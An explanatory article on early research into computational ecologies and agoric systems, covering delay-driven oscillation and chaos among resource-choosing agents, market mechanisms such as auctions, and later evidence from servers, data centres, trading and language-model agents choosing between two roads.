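# What early research on computational ecologies and agoric systems predicted about markets of software agents

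## What were computational ecologies and agoric systems?

Computational ecologies and agoric systems are two ideas from late-1980s computer science about large collections of programs that nobody controls as a whole. In a computational ecology (or computational ecosystem), independent programs choose among shared resources, such as processors and printers, using information that is local, uncertain and out of date. In an agoric system, programs buy and sell such resources under rules that secure ownership of information, access and resources. The name comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting and market place. Both ideas appear in *The Ecology of Computation* (1988), a collection edited by the physicist Bernardo Huberman that applied ecology, game theory, evolutionary biology and market mechanisms to computing.

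The book dealt with open systems, which are distributed systems whose parts belong to different owners with different goals and can join or leave. Huberman, in a magazine article also called *The Ecology of Computation*, contrasted them with the closed systems of traditional computer science, in which a central scheduler with information about the whole system controls when each program runs. In an open system, programs move between workstations, printers and servers without advance information about which are free, and each program makes its own decisions using information that may be late or inconsistent. Huberman thought such programs behaved much like members of a biological community.

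Huberman and Tad Hogg, colleagues at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wanted to know how a large population of such programs behaves. They treated the population roughly as a physicist treats a gas. They specified how often a program reconsiders its choice, what it gains from each resource and how old its information is, then derived how the whole population behaves. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, a later paper by Youssefmir and Huberman, summarises the work as showing that competition for resources combined with delay can produce oscillation and chaos that drive a system far from its best performance.

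Mark Miller and Eric Drexler approached the subject as designers, asking what rules would make such a population productive. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) starts from a change in programming practice. In early programs any routine could alter shared data, and as programs grew, routines increasingly did so in ways that other routines were not designed to handle. Object-oriented programming solved much of this problem by giving each module, or object, private data that others could not touch. Miller and Drexler saw this as a reinvention of property rights. The operating system still allocated processor time and memory centrally, and they proposed extending ownership to those as well.

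In the market Miller and Drexler sketched, every machine resource has an owner who charges objects for using it. Objects pass the cost on to whatever they serve and may add a royalty for their author, so the final user pays for everything the request consumed. If that user also owns the machine, the money circulates inside it. This takes some computation, but the prices help coordinate the work. Miller and Drexler based their case on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge. Thousands of programmers each know something about which tasks matter and which can wait, and no fixed scheduling rule can incorporate all of that knowledge. They did not want a market for every operation, since the overhead of negotiation and accounting would exceed the savings on small transactions. They expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", much like firms in a human economy.

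The two pairs knew each other's work (Miller and Drexler's acknowledgements thank both Hogg and Huberman), but the Xerox group was more cautious about markets. In *Spawn*, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) noted that few empirical or quantitative results confirmed or refuted the idea that the economic approach suited open systems. They also gave reasons why the analogy with human markets might fail. People differ widely in their opinions and in how they decide, and this variety, which a population of similar programs would lack, may steady a human economy. Programs also decide orders of magnitude faster than people, and decision speed strongly affects how a system behaves.

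### Forerunners and successors

Bidding for computer time is older than the book. In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described a futures market for hours on a PDP-1, a computer that served one user at a time. The market ran on paper, and the bidders were people. Each user received tokens according to priority and bid them for blocks of time. A higher bid displaced a lower one, and a user who lost a popular hour could look for a cheaper one at a less desirable time. Miller and Drexler noted that users could neither trade tokens nor lower a bid, which limited the scheme's flexibility.

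In the Contract Net, programs took over the bidding, though they did not use money. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how a processor in a network working on one problem can find a suitable idle processor for a task. The processor with the task, called the manager, announces the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Idle processors rank the announcements they have received and bid on the most attractive, and the manager awards the contract. The contractor can then divide its task and become a manager itself. In Smith's example, a network that maps vehicle traffic, the managers can process signals but have no sensors. Sensor nodes bid to the nearest manager, and each manager picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors.

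Smith doubted that a single priority number could rank tasks, partly because all processors would have to agree on what is important. A price is also a single number, but it doesn't require that agreement, because each bidder works out separately what a thing is worth to it. The scheduler that Malone, Fikes and Howard (1983) designed for networks of personal workstations, in *Enterprise*, did not yet use prices. A workstation that had a task to run broadcast a request, idle machines replied with estimated completion times, and the task usually went to the machine with the earliest estimate. Waldspurger and colleagues report that, in Malone's simulations, pooling tasks this way performed significantly better than running each task on its home machine.

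In a separate comparison of ways to organise communities of agents, Malone argued that human traders need costly contracts because other traders may exploit them, but that programmers could build software traders that don't exploit each other. Miller and Drexler replied that this holds only while one person or team writes all the programs. In an open system, strangers with opposed interests write the programs, which will reflect those interests. Much of the agoric proposal, including secure ownership and reputation services, follows from that reply.

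After 1988 the Xerox group moved from theory towards working systems and remedies for chaotic behaviour. In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman described a way to suppress such behaviour by rewarding programs that use effective strategies. In 1992 Waldspurger and colleagues presented Spawn, a system that auctioned idle workstation time. Huberman and Hogg's *Distributed Computation as an Economic System* (1995) brought the subject to economists and suggested that economics might offer new ways to design distributed computing.

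One of Spawn's designers, Jeffrey Kephart, had moved to IBM, where the Information Economies group studied the same question for the commercial Internet. Agents would now trade information and services as well as processor time. In *Dynamic Pricing by Software Agents* (2000), Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald described an economy in which billions of software agents trade with people and with one another. They studied shopbots, programs that compare sellers' prices for a buyer, and pricebots, programs that set prices for a seller. Like the Xerox group, they found both beneficial and harmful collective behaviour.

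### The economics behind the proposals

Prices let a program decide whether to use a resource without information about which other programs need it or why. In Miller and Drexler's example, a program has computed a result and can either keep it in memory or discard it and recompute it on request. It should keep the result when storage costs less than the rate of requests multiplied by the cost of recomputing. For instance, if storage costs 3 units an hour, recomputing costs 1 unit, and 5 requests arrive each hour, keeping the result costs 3 units an hour and discarding it costs 5, so the program keeps it. If other programs' demand raises the storage price to 6, the program discards the result and frees the memory for them.

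The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of the best alternative use that someone has to give up. Miller and Drexler illustrated it with two computers, a Vax 780 with an attached array processor and a slower Vax 750 without one, and two tasks. A high-priority theorem prover slightly prefers the 780. A lower-priority simulation of fluid flow needs the array processor badly. Enterprise would give the 780 to the theorem prover because of its priority. Some invented figures show what this wastes:

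| Task | Value of running on the 780 | Value of running on the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 10 | 9 |
| Fluid simulation | 8 | 1 |

Allocation by priority yields 10 + 1 = 11, while the opposite assignment yields 9 + 8 = 17. When the theorem prover takes the 780, it gains 1 and the simulation loses 7. A priority number does not reflect that loss, but prices do. If the 780 costs between 1 and 7 more than the 750, the theorem prover does better on the cheaper machine and the simulation does better on the more expensive one, so each makes the efficient choice by considering only its own payoff.

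An equilibrium is a state in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose 90 people each have one job to print, and they share a fast printer that handles two jobs a minute and a slow one that handles one. With 60 jobs at the fast printer and 30 at the slow one, both queues take half an hour and nobody has a reason to switch. In a market, the equilibrium price is the one at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. A population won't necessarily reach an equilibrium, even if one exists. If all 90 people saw the same outdated report that the slow printer was empty, they might all send their jobs there.

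Spawn used sealed second-price auctions, in which bidders can't see each other's bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three programs value a slice of processor time at 10, 7 and 4. If each bids its true value, the first wins and pays 7. It would still pay 7 if it bid 8 or 20, but if it bid 6 it would lose a slice it values at 10 and could have bought for 7. The second program could win by bidding 11, but it would then pay 10 for a slice it values at 7. No program gains by misstating its value, so even a simple program can bid its true value without predicting its rivals' bids.

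With a posted price, by contrast, the seller announces a price and the buyer accepts or refuses it, as in a shop. This takes less communication than an auction, but the seller, or a pricebot that automates the task, has to guess what buyers will pay and what competing sellers will charge.

### From simple programs to language-model agents

In 1988, Miller and Drexler conceded that software traders would at first be far simpler than people, and that the analogy with human markets could not by itself show that they would cope. As evidence, they cited laboratory experiments on double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. The human subjects traded abstract tokens, communicated only through bids and acceptances, and did not know one another's preferences, yet prices quickly converged on levels that are optimal in economic theory. Spencer Star then ran double auctions among programs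 with simple decision procedures and got comparable efficiency. For harder cases, Miller and Drexler proposed that a simple program delegate its bargaining to a specialised business agent. They thought the scheme did not need artificial intelligence.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. It can do much of what those laboratory markets excluded, such as read a product description, haggle in ordinary language and draw on what its training text contained about business. It can also be misled by a seller's text, unlike a program that reads only numbers. Huberman and Hogg could put a program's choice into an equation, but a language-model agent's decision rule is not written down anywhere, so finding out how it sets a price requires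 running it and observing what it does.

In 1988 it was natural to assume that programs from different owners would come from different authors. Today thousands of owners can run agents on the same model, and those agents may respond alike to the same news. This strengthens Waldspurger and colleagues' worry about populations of similar programs. Results that depend mainly on delay and crowding should carry over to any agents that move promptly towards whatever looks better, but those that depend on a particular rule for changing prices need new tests.

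### The claims and how to judge them

The literature from 1988 to 2000 contains ten main claims that later experience can test:

- Programs that choose among shared resources on delayed information will overshoot, so that use of each resource swings up and down and may become chaotic.
- Rewarding the strategies that work will turn a uniform population into a varied one and so restore stability.
- Even a stabilised population will suffer occasional bursts of instability, as Youssefmir and Huberman found in simulations with thousands of agents.
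- Programs that set prices for price-sensitive buyers will mostly fall into cyclical price wars, according to analysis and simulations by Jakka Sairamesh and Kephart at IBM.
- Programs will fail to sustain goods that are open to all, and Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, added that poor information can cause this even where the whole system has a single goal.
- Making each program own and pay for the processor time and memory it uses will prevent overuse.
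- Auctions among simple programs can divide computer time well without a central scheduler.
- Charging for each use of software, instead of for each copy, will encourage people to build programs out of other people's components.
- Programs written by strangers can trade safely if they rely on capabilities (unforgeable references that both name an object and give the right to use it) and on positive reputation systems, which seek partners with good records instead of avoiding those with bad ones.
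- The larger and more diverse computer systems become, the more they will gain from markets over central planning.

Each claim gets one of three verdicts. It is seen in the same kind of system if independent programs, deciding about real resources or real sales, behaved as predicted and for the predicted reason. It is seen only in an analogous system if the evidence comes from human markets, from a laboratory market with invented goods, or from a network in which one company controls all the programs. It is not borne out if suitable systems have run long enough to show the effect but haven't. The original papers' simulations show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which is weaker evidence than any of these verdicts requires.

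Several of the claims concern designs, and how widely a design spread does not show how good it was. Builders may adopt auctions or capabilities for reasons unrelated to the agoric argument, or pass over a sound design because switching costs too much. If nobody adopted a design, that counts against the forecast that it would spread, but the design might still have worked.

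## Why did theory predict that software agents would overshoot and oscillate?

The prediction comes from an equation that Huberman and Hogg published in 1988 in their chapter of *The Ecology of Computation*. The equation describes many agents choosing between two resources, such as two servers. It tracks f, the share of agents using resource 1, while the rest use resource 2.

An agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, on average α times per unit of time, independently of all the others. Write ρ for the probability that an agent prefers resource 1 when it reconsiders. During a short interval dt, a fraction α dt of the agents reconsider. As a share of the whole population, α dt × f(1 − ρ) leave resource 1 and α dt × (1 − f)ρ join it. Subtracting departures from arrivals leaves α dt × (ρ − f), which gives the equation:

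df/dt = −α(f − ρ)

So f always moves towards ρ, and it moves faster the further away it is.

The value of ρ depends on the payoffs, G1 and G2, which agents observe imperfectly. Each agent sees each payoff with its own random error, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and picks whichever resource looks better. Youssefmir and Huberman write the resulting probability as

ρ = ½ [1 + erf((G1 − G2) / 2σ)]

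where erf is the error function, a standard function for areas under a bell curve. If the payoffs are equal, ρ is one half. If resource 1 pays more by an amount σ, 76 per cent of the agents who reconsider prefer it, and if it pays more by 3σ, 98 per cent do. When σ is small, even a slight difference in payoff sends nearly everyone the same way.

Payoffs depend on how many agents use each resource, so ρ depends on f. The number of agents using each resource stays constant at a fixed point, a value of f for which ρ(f) = f. Agents still switch resources there, but as many join each one as leave it.

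### What delay does

Now suppose that agents see the payoffs as they stood τ time units ago, so that ρ at time t depends on f at time t − τ. Youssefmir and Huberman used these payoffs in their simulations:

G1 = 4 + 7f − 5.333f²

G2 = 7 − 3(1 − f)

The payoff from resource 1 rises as more agents use it, until about two thirds of them do, and then falls. The payoff from resource 2 only falls as more agents use it. The two payoffs are equal, at 6.25 each, when three quarters of the agents use resource 1 (f = 0.75). The average payoff over all agents also peaks there, so a central planner could not improve on a population that settled at that point.

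The effect of delay is easiest to follow without noise. Let σ = 0 and α = 1, and let the information be one time unit old. Agents who reconsider choose resource 1 whenever the share they see is below 0.75. When f rises through 0.75, they still see the earlier, lower share and keep choosing resource 1. By the time they see the crossing, f has reached 0.91. Everyone who reconsiders then picks resource 2, and f falls back through 0.75 within 0.2 time units. The agents see this one unit late too, so f drops to 0.28 before it rises again. The swing then repeats every 3.25 time units indefinitely. The payoff averages 5.93 over a full swing, about 5 per cent below what the agents would earn at equilibrium.

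Each agent in this example makes the best choice for the situation it sees. The overshoot comes from agents that keep arriving after the crossing but before they can learn of it.

That interval includes more than the time a message spends on a network. In *Managing Information in Queues*, Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016) studied a similar model of customers choosing between queues. They counted both the age of a report and the time a customer takes to act on it. In one of their examples, a Florida hospital's website showed an emergency-room waiting time at 4:04 p.m. that had been measured twenty minutes earlier. A patient who then drove to the hospital would have added the travel time to that delay.

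### The critical delay

With noise, the population can tolerate some delay. To find out how much, suppose that f is off its fixed point by a small amount u. This changes ρ by ρ′u, where ρ′ is the slope of ρ at the fixed point. The slope is negative when extra users make a resource less attractive. The disturbance then follows

du/dt = −αu(t) + αρ′u(t − τ)

The term −αu(t) is a damping effect: the surplus agents reconsider one by one. The term αρ′u(t − τ) is the population's reaction to the disturbance as it stood τ ago. On the boundary between dying out and growing, the disturbance oscillates at a constant size with some frequency ω. Substituting u = e^(iωt) and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

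cos ωτ = 1/ρ′ and ω = −αρ′ sin ωτ

Squaring and adding these eliminates τ and leaves ω = α√(ρ′² − 1). Putting that back into the cosine condition gives the delay at which oscillation starts:

τ = arccos(1/ρ′) / (α√(ρ′² − 1))

If ρ′ lies between −1 and 0, no such frequency exists and the fixed point is stable however long the delay. For example, if 100 extra agents at resource 1 later cause fewer than 100 others to stay away, each swing is smaller than the last, but if they cause more than 100 to stay away, the swings can grow, depending on the delay.

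Pender and colleagues derived the same formula for queues, where the rate at which customers finish service takes the place of α. With ten arrivals per unit of time and a service rate of one, the critical delay is about 0.36. Their numerical solutions settled at a delay of 0.34 and oscillated at 0.40. They also proved that once the delay has destabilised the queues, lengthening it further never restores stability.

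In Youssefmir and Huberman's example, with σ = 0.25 and α = 1, noise shifts the fixed point from 0.75 to 0.70. The slope there is −3.41, so the critical delay is 0.573 time units, and the first oscillations repeat about every 1.9 time units. Each agent reconsiders once per time unit on average, so oscillations start when information is little more than half as old as the average gap between an agent's decisions. If the agents reconsidered ten times as often, the critical delay would be 0.057. Faster decisions help only if information also arrives faster, which is why Waldspurger and colleagues worried about the speed of programs.

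### What noise costs and what it buys

Noise flattens ρ. When agents see payoffs blurred by independent errors, a small change in the true payoffs alters the choices of only some of them, so the population reacts less sharply. It also pulls the fixed point away from the best allocation, towards an even split. Repeating the calculation for other noise levels shows how the two effects trade off:

| Noise σ | Share on resource 1 at rest | Slope ρ′ | Critical delay | Average payoff at rest |
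|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.73 | −8.8 | 0.19 | 6.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | −3.4 | 0.57 | 6.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | −1.6 | 1.8 | 6.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.7 | none | 6.13 |

At σ = 1 the population is stable at any delay, and the agents lose about 2 per cent of the average payoff, less than the 5 per cent that the noise-free agents lost by oscillating. When information is one time unit old, agents who judge payoffs badly do better as a group than agents who judge them perfectly.

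This depends on each agent making its own errors. If all agents read the same wrong report, their errors don't average out, and they all move together. Differences between agents can have the same effect as noise. Huberman and Glance report in *Beliefs and Cooperation* that when individuals' beliefs vary around a common set, the variation acts as an additional source of uncertainty.

### Simulations and chaos

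The equation leaves out the random fluctuations of a finite population, so it needed to be tested against simulations of individual agents. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman did this in *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems* (1989) and found that oscillation did reduce the payoff for everyone. Billard, in *Learning in Multi-Level Stochastic Games with Delayed Information* (2013), writes that the simulations agreed with the equation. The population may settle, oscillate with shrinking swings, oscillate persistently or become chaotic, moving irregularly even though nothing random drives it.

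Averaging many simulation runs can hide the oscillations that theory predicts. Chance shifts the timing of the swings slightly in every run, so peaks in one run eventually coincide with troughs in another, and the average becomes nearly flat even though every run is still swinging. Billard, following Kephart, Hogg and Huberman, recommends looking for the oscillation within each run before averaging. The same problem can arise when someone monitors a large system through averages over many separate markets or server clusters.

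The prediction of oscillation applies to any crowded resource when information is delayed, but chaos also needs a more particular payoff, such as that of a service that improves with use before it becomes overloaded. When the delay is very long, the population has time to move almost all the way to ρ before its information changes, so each new share is roughly the value of ρ at the old share. If both resources got steadily worse with use, ρ would fall steadily as f rose, and repeating the step could at most make the share alternate between two values. But resource 1 in the example gets better with use at first, so as f goes from 0 to 1, ρ starts at one half, rises close to 1 and then falls to nearly 0. Repeating a step with such a hump is a standard way to generate complicated behaviour. Starting from an even split, 97 per cent of agents choose resource 1 in the next step, and almost all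 of them leave once they see the crowd. With nobody at resource 1, both payoffs equal 4, so the agents split evenly again and the sequence restarts. At more moderate delays the steps are less distinct, and Youssefmir and Huberman describe the same population as quite chaotic when most agents act on information 5 time units old.

### How much depends on the model

Real agents won't reconsider at perfectly random moments or make errors that follow a bell curve, and the exact critical delay depends on such details. *Queues with Delayed Information* (2022) is largely about how nonlinearity in customers' choice function changes that delay. But the instability itself still appears in several quite different models that make other assumptions.

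Billard's agents were learning automata, simple programs that make an action more likely after a reward and less likely after a penalty. Two of them repeatedly decided whether to form a group and which action to take, each using outdated information about the other's probabilities. In one game, lasting oscillation began at a delay between 100 and 150 steps, and in another a chaotic pattern appeared at a very long delay. The behaviour depended on the delay multiplied by the size of the learning step, much as behaviour in the Huberman-Hogg equation depends on the delay multiplied by α, so an agent that learns in smaller steps can remain stable with older information.

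*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models a population in which agents gain by breaking a rule and an institution punishes rule-breakers based on how many there were some time ago. A small disturbance u in this model follows du/dt = −bu(t − Δ), where Δ is the delay and b measures how strongly the population responds. Lasting oscillation starts when bΔ reaches π/2. Unlike the Huberman-Hogg model, this equation has no damping term, so even a weak response will cause oscillation if the delay is long enough. Itkin also proved that, for the model's family of S-shaped punishment rules, the oscillations grow gradually from zero rather than exploding as the delay passes its critical value.

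Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network and compared three ways of deciding. Agents that reacted at once to the latest alarm level, with no memory, were stable in every run without delay. With delays above 8 steps, 96 per cent of their runs ended in what Itkin terms runaway, meaning large swings past a set share of rule-breakers. Agents with a fixed policy never did this at any delay. Agents that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action from experience, fell in between, with 66 per cent runaway at a delay of 20. Past punishments stayed in their estimates and made them slower to exploit a quiet period. But even without delay, only about 42 per cent of their runs were stable. Itkin simulated an invented institution, so the percentages won't transfer to other settings. The comparison does separate learning from quick reaction, and quick reaction turns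 out to be the main source of runaway. In the Huberman-Hogg model, quick reaction corresponds to a steep ρ.

Late information does not always cause instability. Itkin cites 2012 work by Iijima on a class of step-by-step models in which a mixed population stays stable at any delay. Delay causes instability only when the agents respond strongly to the late information and in a way that lets their responses build up.

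### Agents that predict

Agents with old information could try to work out the present state from it. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman studied two kinds of agent that do this in *Collective Behavior of Predictive Agents* (1990). Technical analysts, named after the stock traders who study price charts, extrapolate from the system's recent behaviour. They respond well to change but can't account for the effect of their own behaviour. System analysts model how the other agents decide and calculate the present state from that. They did extremely well when their model was very accurate but could do very badly when it was only slightly wrong. The most successful design was a hybrid that kept adjusting its model of the other agents to fit what it observed.

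More recent work on queues shows that extrapolating from a trend can help only up to a point. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) models customers who receive a weighted sum of a queue's length and its rate of change, both out of date. It proves that one particular weight on the rate of change maximises the delay at which oscillation begins. A smaller weight wastes useful information, and a larger one makes customers overreact to the trend.

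A similar calculation for Youssefmir and Huberman's example suggests that the gain is small. Suppose that agents add the old rate of change of f, multiplied by a weight w, to the old value of f. Without this correction, the critical delay is 0.573. The best weight, around 0.11, raises it by only 10 per cent, to 0.630. A weight of 0.2 lowers it to 0.565, so the agents would do better to ignore the trend. This happens because all the agents extrapolate in the same way, and each one's prediction leaves out the others' reactions to the same prediction.

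### Rewarding strategies that work

Hogg and Huberman's own remedy does not require any agent to understand the system. In the reward mechanism of *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, agents choose among strategies as well as among resources. In the simplest version, a strategy is just a delay: some agents act on information 5 time units old, others on information 10 or 40 units old. Agents reconsider their strategy at a rate γ. The probability that they pick strategy s is

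η_s = payoff earned by all users of s / payoff earned by all agents

If the users of a strategy make up 10 per cent of the population and earn 12 per cent of the total payoff, then 12 per cent of the agents who are reconsidering will adopt it, and its share of the population will grow. That share, f_s, follows df_s/dt = −γ(f_s − η_s), where γ is the rate at which agents reconsider and η_s is the strategy's share of the total payoff. The equation for resources has the same form.

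When a population swings regularly, an agent can gain from using older information, because information exactly one full swing old matches the present. In the noise-free example above, where a swing lasts 3.25 time units, an agent with a delay of 3.25 would have an accurate picture of the current state and could choose the less crowded resource while everyone else moved to the other one. Such an agent earns more than average, so others adopt its strategy.

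As they do, the swing weakens, because agents with different delays react to the same event at different times. If half the agents have a delay half a swing longer than the other half's, one group moves towards resource 1 while the other moves away from it, and the two moves cancel. In the stability calculation, the single reaction term becomes an average over all the delays in use. With a slope of −3.41, a slow swing dies out once this cancelling reduces the combined reaction below about 29 per cent of what identical agents would produce.

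Youssefmir and Huberman illustrate the mechanism with 100 strategies, whose delays are evenly spaced from 5 to 45 time units. At the start, 99 per cent of the agents use the shortest delay. Because the shortest delay is almost nine times the critical delay, a population using any one of these strategies alone would be unstable. In the solution of the equations, the allocation swings chaotically at first and then becomes steady, with the agents spread over many delays. It becomes steady again after a sudden disturbance. *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* describes the series of distinct changes in behaviour between chaos and the steady state, and establishes the minimum diversity that the population needs for stability.

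The mechanism doesn't need a central controller to find the stable mix. An agent can roughly follow the rule by copying a few neighbours that seem to be doing well or by keeping a record of its own results. However, the mechanism assumes that agents have a variety of strategies to choose from and can tell which ones work well.

### Why the bursts return

That last assumption fails once the reward mechanism has stabilized the population. Strategies differ in payoff only while the population is swinging. When it is at rest, old and new information are the same, so every delay leads to the same choices and earns the same payoff. Formally, η_s then equals f_s, and rewards no longer change the mix of strategies. Many mixes are stable, and random switching moves the population among them in what Youssefmir and Huberman describe as a random walk. Eventually it may reach an unstable mix. The swings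 then return, strategies again differ in payoff, and the reward mechanism drives the population back to a stable mix, usually a different one. The result is long quiet periods interrupted by bursts of instability, a pattern they call clustered volatility.

Youssefmir and Huberman found these bursts by simulating 5,000 agents with the same payoffs and 100 delays. The equations for average behaviour don't produce the bursts because they leave out random switching. To keep every strategy available, the simulation changed the reward rule slightly so that agents could not leave a strategy with fewer than five users. The share of agents using resource 1 mostly fluctuated slightly around its predicted value, but occasionally it swung widely. Bursts also occurred in another simulation of 5,000 agents, in which everyone had the same delay of 10 time units and the 20 strategies were different degrees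 of preference for one resource over the other.

A smaller simulation with 2,000 agents shows the cause more clearly. These agents had only three strategies, with delays of 0, 3 and 5 time units, so Youssefmir and Huberman could map every possible mix of strategies and mark which were stable. The stable region was large. For instance, the stability equation implies that if slightly more than 35 per cent of the agents use current information, the population is stable however the rest are split between the other two delays. When Youssefmir and Huberman plotted the simulated population on the map, it wandered within the stable region with no apparent direction. A burst began when the population crossed the boundary, and the burst pushed it back inside.

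The bursts were rare but took a long time to die down when the rate of strategy switching, γ, was 0.01, and were frequent but short when it was 0.2. A designer can choose between these, but the model does not identify a rate that makes bursts both rare and short. Freezing the mix of strategies as soon as it became stable would stop the drift, but the population might then be unable to adapt if the payoffs later changed.

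As the number of agents grows, ordinary random fluctuations in f shrink relative to the population because the fixed point keeps pulling f back. A larger population gives less protection against bursts, because nothing pulls the strategy mix back while it is inside the stable region, and even small random steps can add up. Trying strategies at random doesn't necessarily help either. It pushes the mix towards equal use of all strategies, which makes bursts more likely if that mix is unstable.

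Youssefmir and Huberman suggested that the same process might explain why turbulent days in stock and currency markets come in clusters. They noted, however, that under high inflation, similar bursts in exchange rates might instead be the market's amplified response to outside events. Telling the two causes apart would require data on the strategies traders were using before a burst, as well as the prices themselves.

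### Getting stuck

A population of agents can also stay with a worse option because chance fails to move it to a better one. If a resource becomes more useful as more agents use it, as a shared data format might, there can be two fixed points: one where most agents use the better option, and one where most use the worse option because everyone else does. Ceccatto and Huberman analysed such cases in *Persistence of Nonoptimal Strategies* (1989). A population that starts in the worse state can stay there for a very long time. That state is metastable, meaning that the population returns to it after small disturbances but not after a large enough one.

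The agents can escape only if a sizeable share of them happen to make the same unusual choice at about the same time. Suppose each agent makes that choice 10 per cent of the time and 30 per cent of them must make it together. The chance of this at any given moment is about 7 per cent with 10 agents and about one in 40 million with 100. Huberman and Glance found the same pattern in groups whose members decide whether to contribute to a common good. The time before a group moves to its better state grows exponentially with the group's size, and the move is sudden and unpredictable.

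Delay matters in these groups too, but its effect depends on what members believe. Huberman and Glance distinguish two kinds of expectations. Members with bandwagon expectations think others will imitate them most when the majority already contributes. Those with opportunistic expectations think a little shirking will go unnoticed in a group that mostly contributes. Opportunists stop contributing when contributions are high and start again when they are low, which is the same kind of feedback as crowding at a server. If delays are long enough, the state in which most of them contribute is replaced by oscillations and chaos.

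## Have the predicted oscillations appeared in real systems?

Delayed information has produced the predicted swings in simulations of air traffic and servers, and in the routing of data-centre traffic. Crashes in automated financial markets look similar but work differently. Language-model agents sometimes swing between resources too. In other experiments they all crowd onto one resource and leave another almost empty, which the early papers did not predict.

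### Aircraft, servers and data centres

The 1989 two-resource model left out nearly all the detail of real systems. The same oscillations later appeared in a more realistic simulation of future air-traffic management, so they are not just a product of the model's simplicity.

How much the swings harm performance depends on the resource. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, simulated 20 consumers and two identical servers. Each consumer sends a job to the server that seems to have the shorter queue, waits for the result, pauses and sends another. The swings grew with the delay in queue information until, at times, every consumer was using one server while the other stood idle. Yet with a delay of 100 time units, the average job took 167 units instead of 160, only 4 per cent longer. A queue limits the loss because a server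 with a backlog keeps working after new jobs stop arriving. In a second simulation, the servers had no queues and offered 15 places of decreasing quality, like seats in a cinema. There the same delay cut average quality from 9.6 to 7.6, a fall of 21 per cent.

Klein and colleagues wanted a remedy that does not depend on how the consumers choose. Hogg and Huberman's reward mechanism needs agents that switch strategies, and in an open system nobody can make other people's agents do that. In the 2008 simulations, each server instead rejects new requests at random, more often the busier it is, and rejected consumers go to the other server. The servers base their rejections on their own current load, which the consumers don't know. When the consumers' information was 100 units old, this brought the average job time back to 161 and average quality back to 9.6. But the servers rejected about a third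 of requests in the first simulation and two thirds in the second, where the number of completed jobs fell by about a tenth.

Random rejection is wasteful when nothing is oscillating, so Klein and colleagues had each server check its recent load for a regular cycle before rejecting anything. Each server also compared its load with the other's. Swings caused by delay move the two loads in opposite directions, because consumers leaving one server arrive at the other, whereas a change in total demand moves both loads the same way. With the cycle check and no delay, the servers with queues rejected nothing.

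Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, found that spreading misinformation about queues also damped the oscillations and improved performance over a wide range of conditions. The misinformation presumably works like the noise in Huberman and Hogg's equation, provided that consumers receive different false reports.

Data-centre networks have the same problem on a much shorter timescale. A switch can send each packet down whichever path reports the shortest queue, but according to *PSP* (2026), a paper on balancing traffic between paths, those reports are often several and sometimes tens of microseconds old. Traffic then herds onto paths that were recently empty, and the oscillations can grow. The mechanism is the one in the equation, but one operator usually controls all the switches, so the case is only analogous to an open system. The operator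 can also change the rule. If a switch with ten paths compares only two, picked at random for each packet, even a path that looks empty will attract at most a fifth of the packets, however old the report is.

### Automated trading

People have worried about fast trading programs since the time of the Xerox work. Klein and colleagues cite the argument that program trading helped cause the 1987 stock-market crash by executing trades at unprecedented speed and volume.

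The best-known later case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. American regulators traced it partly to a program selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts at a pace based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. Futures stopped falling after the exchange halted trading in them for five seconds.

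In the flash crash, as in the Xerox model, programs reacted quickly to a signal that their own actions had changed. But selling in the crash led to more selling, whereas crowding in the model drives agents away. That feedback would have been dangerous even if the programs' information had been fully up to date. The crash was also a single fall and recovery, not a repeated swing between two alternatives. It supports the general warning about fast programs, but it isn't evidence for the model's equation.

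Much shorter disturbances are common. Between 2006 and 2011, US share prices had thousands of crashes and spikes that each lasted less than about a second and a half. They resemble Youssefmir and Huberman's bursts in that they interrupt long quiet periods. But a single large order can produce the same price pattern by using up all the offers near the current price, without any drift in the mix of strategies.

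### Language-model agents on two roads

A game with two roads provides the closest match to the theory among experiments with language models. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, choose a road once a day for 60 days. Travel time in minutes was 20 plus 80 times the share of drivers on the road, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Each agent saw its own last five trips, and most groups also received a daily message. There were ten runs of each version:

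| Daily message | Average share on the busier road | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 73% | 71 min |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 63% | 64 min |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 97% | 95 min |

Without a message, the agents oscillated. One group that started with a 21:29 split between the roads moved to 29:21 and then to 2:48, after which most of its agents kept switching back and forth. Across the ten runs, 99 per cent of agents changed roads on a typical day. The equation predicts this kind of oscillation when delays are very long. All the agents choose at the same moment, so even the latest result, from the day before, is one full decision old.

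The warning produced the same crowding without the swings. Agents stayed off the emptier road because they expected a rush that never came. At a 47:3 split, a driver on the busy road could have cut the trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Few switched, and all ten groups were still stuck when the runs were extended to 100 days. Like Kephart, Hogg and Huberman's system analysts, the agents relied on a model of the other agents. Their model was completely wrong, and daily slow trips didn't correct it.

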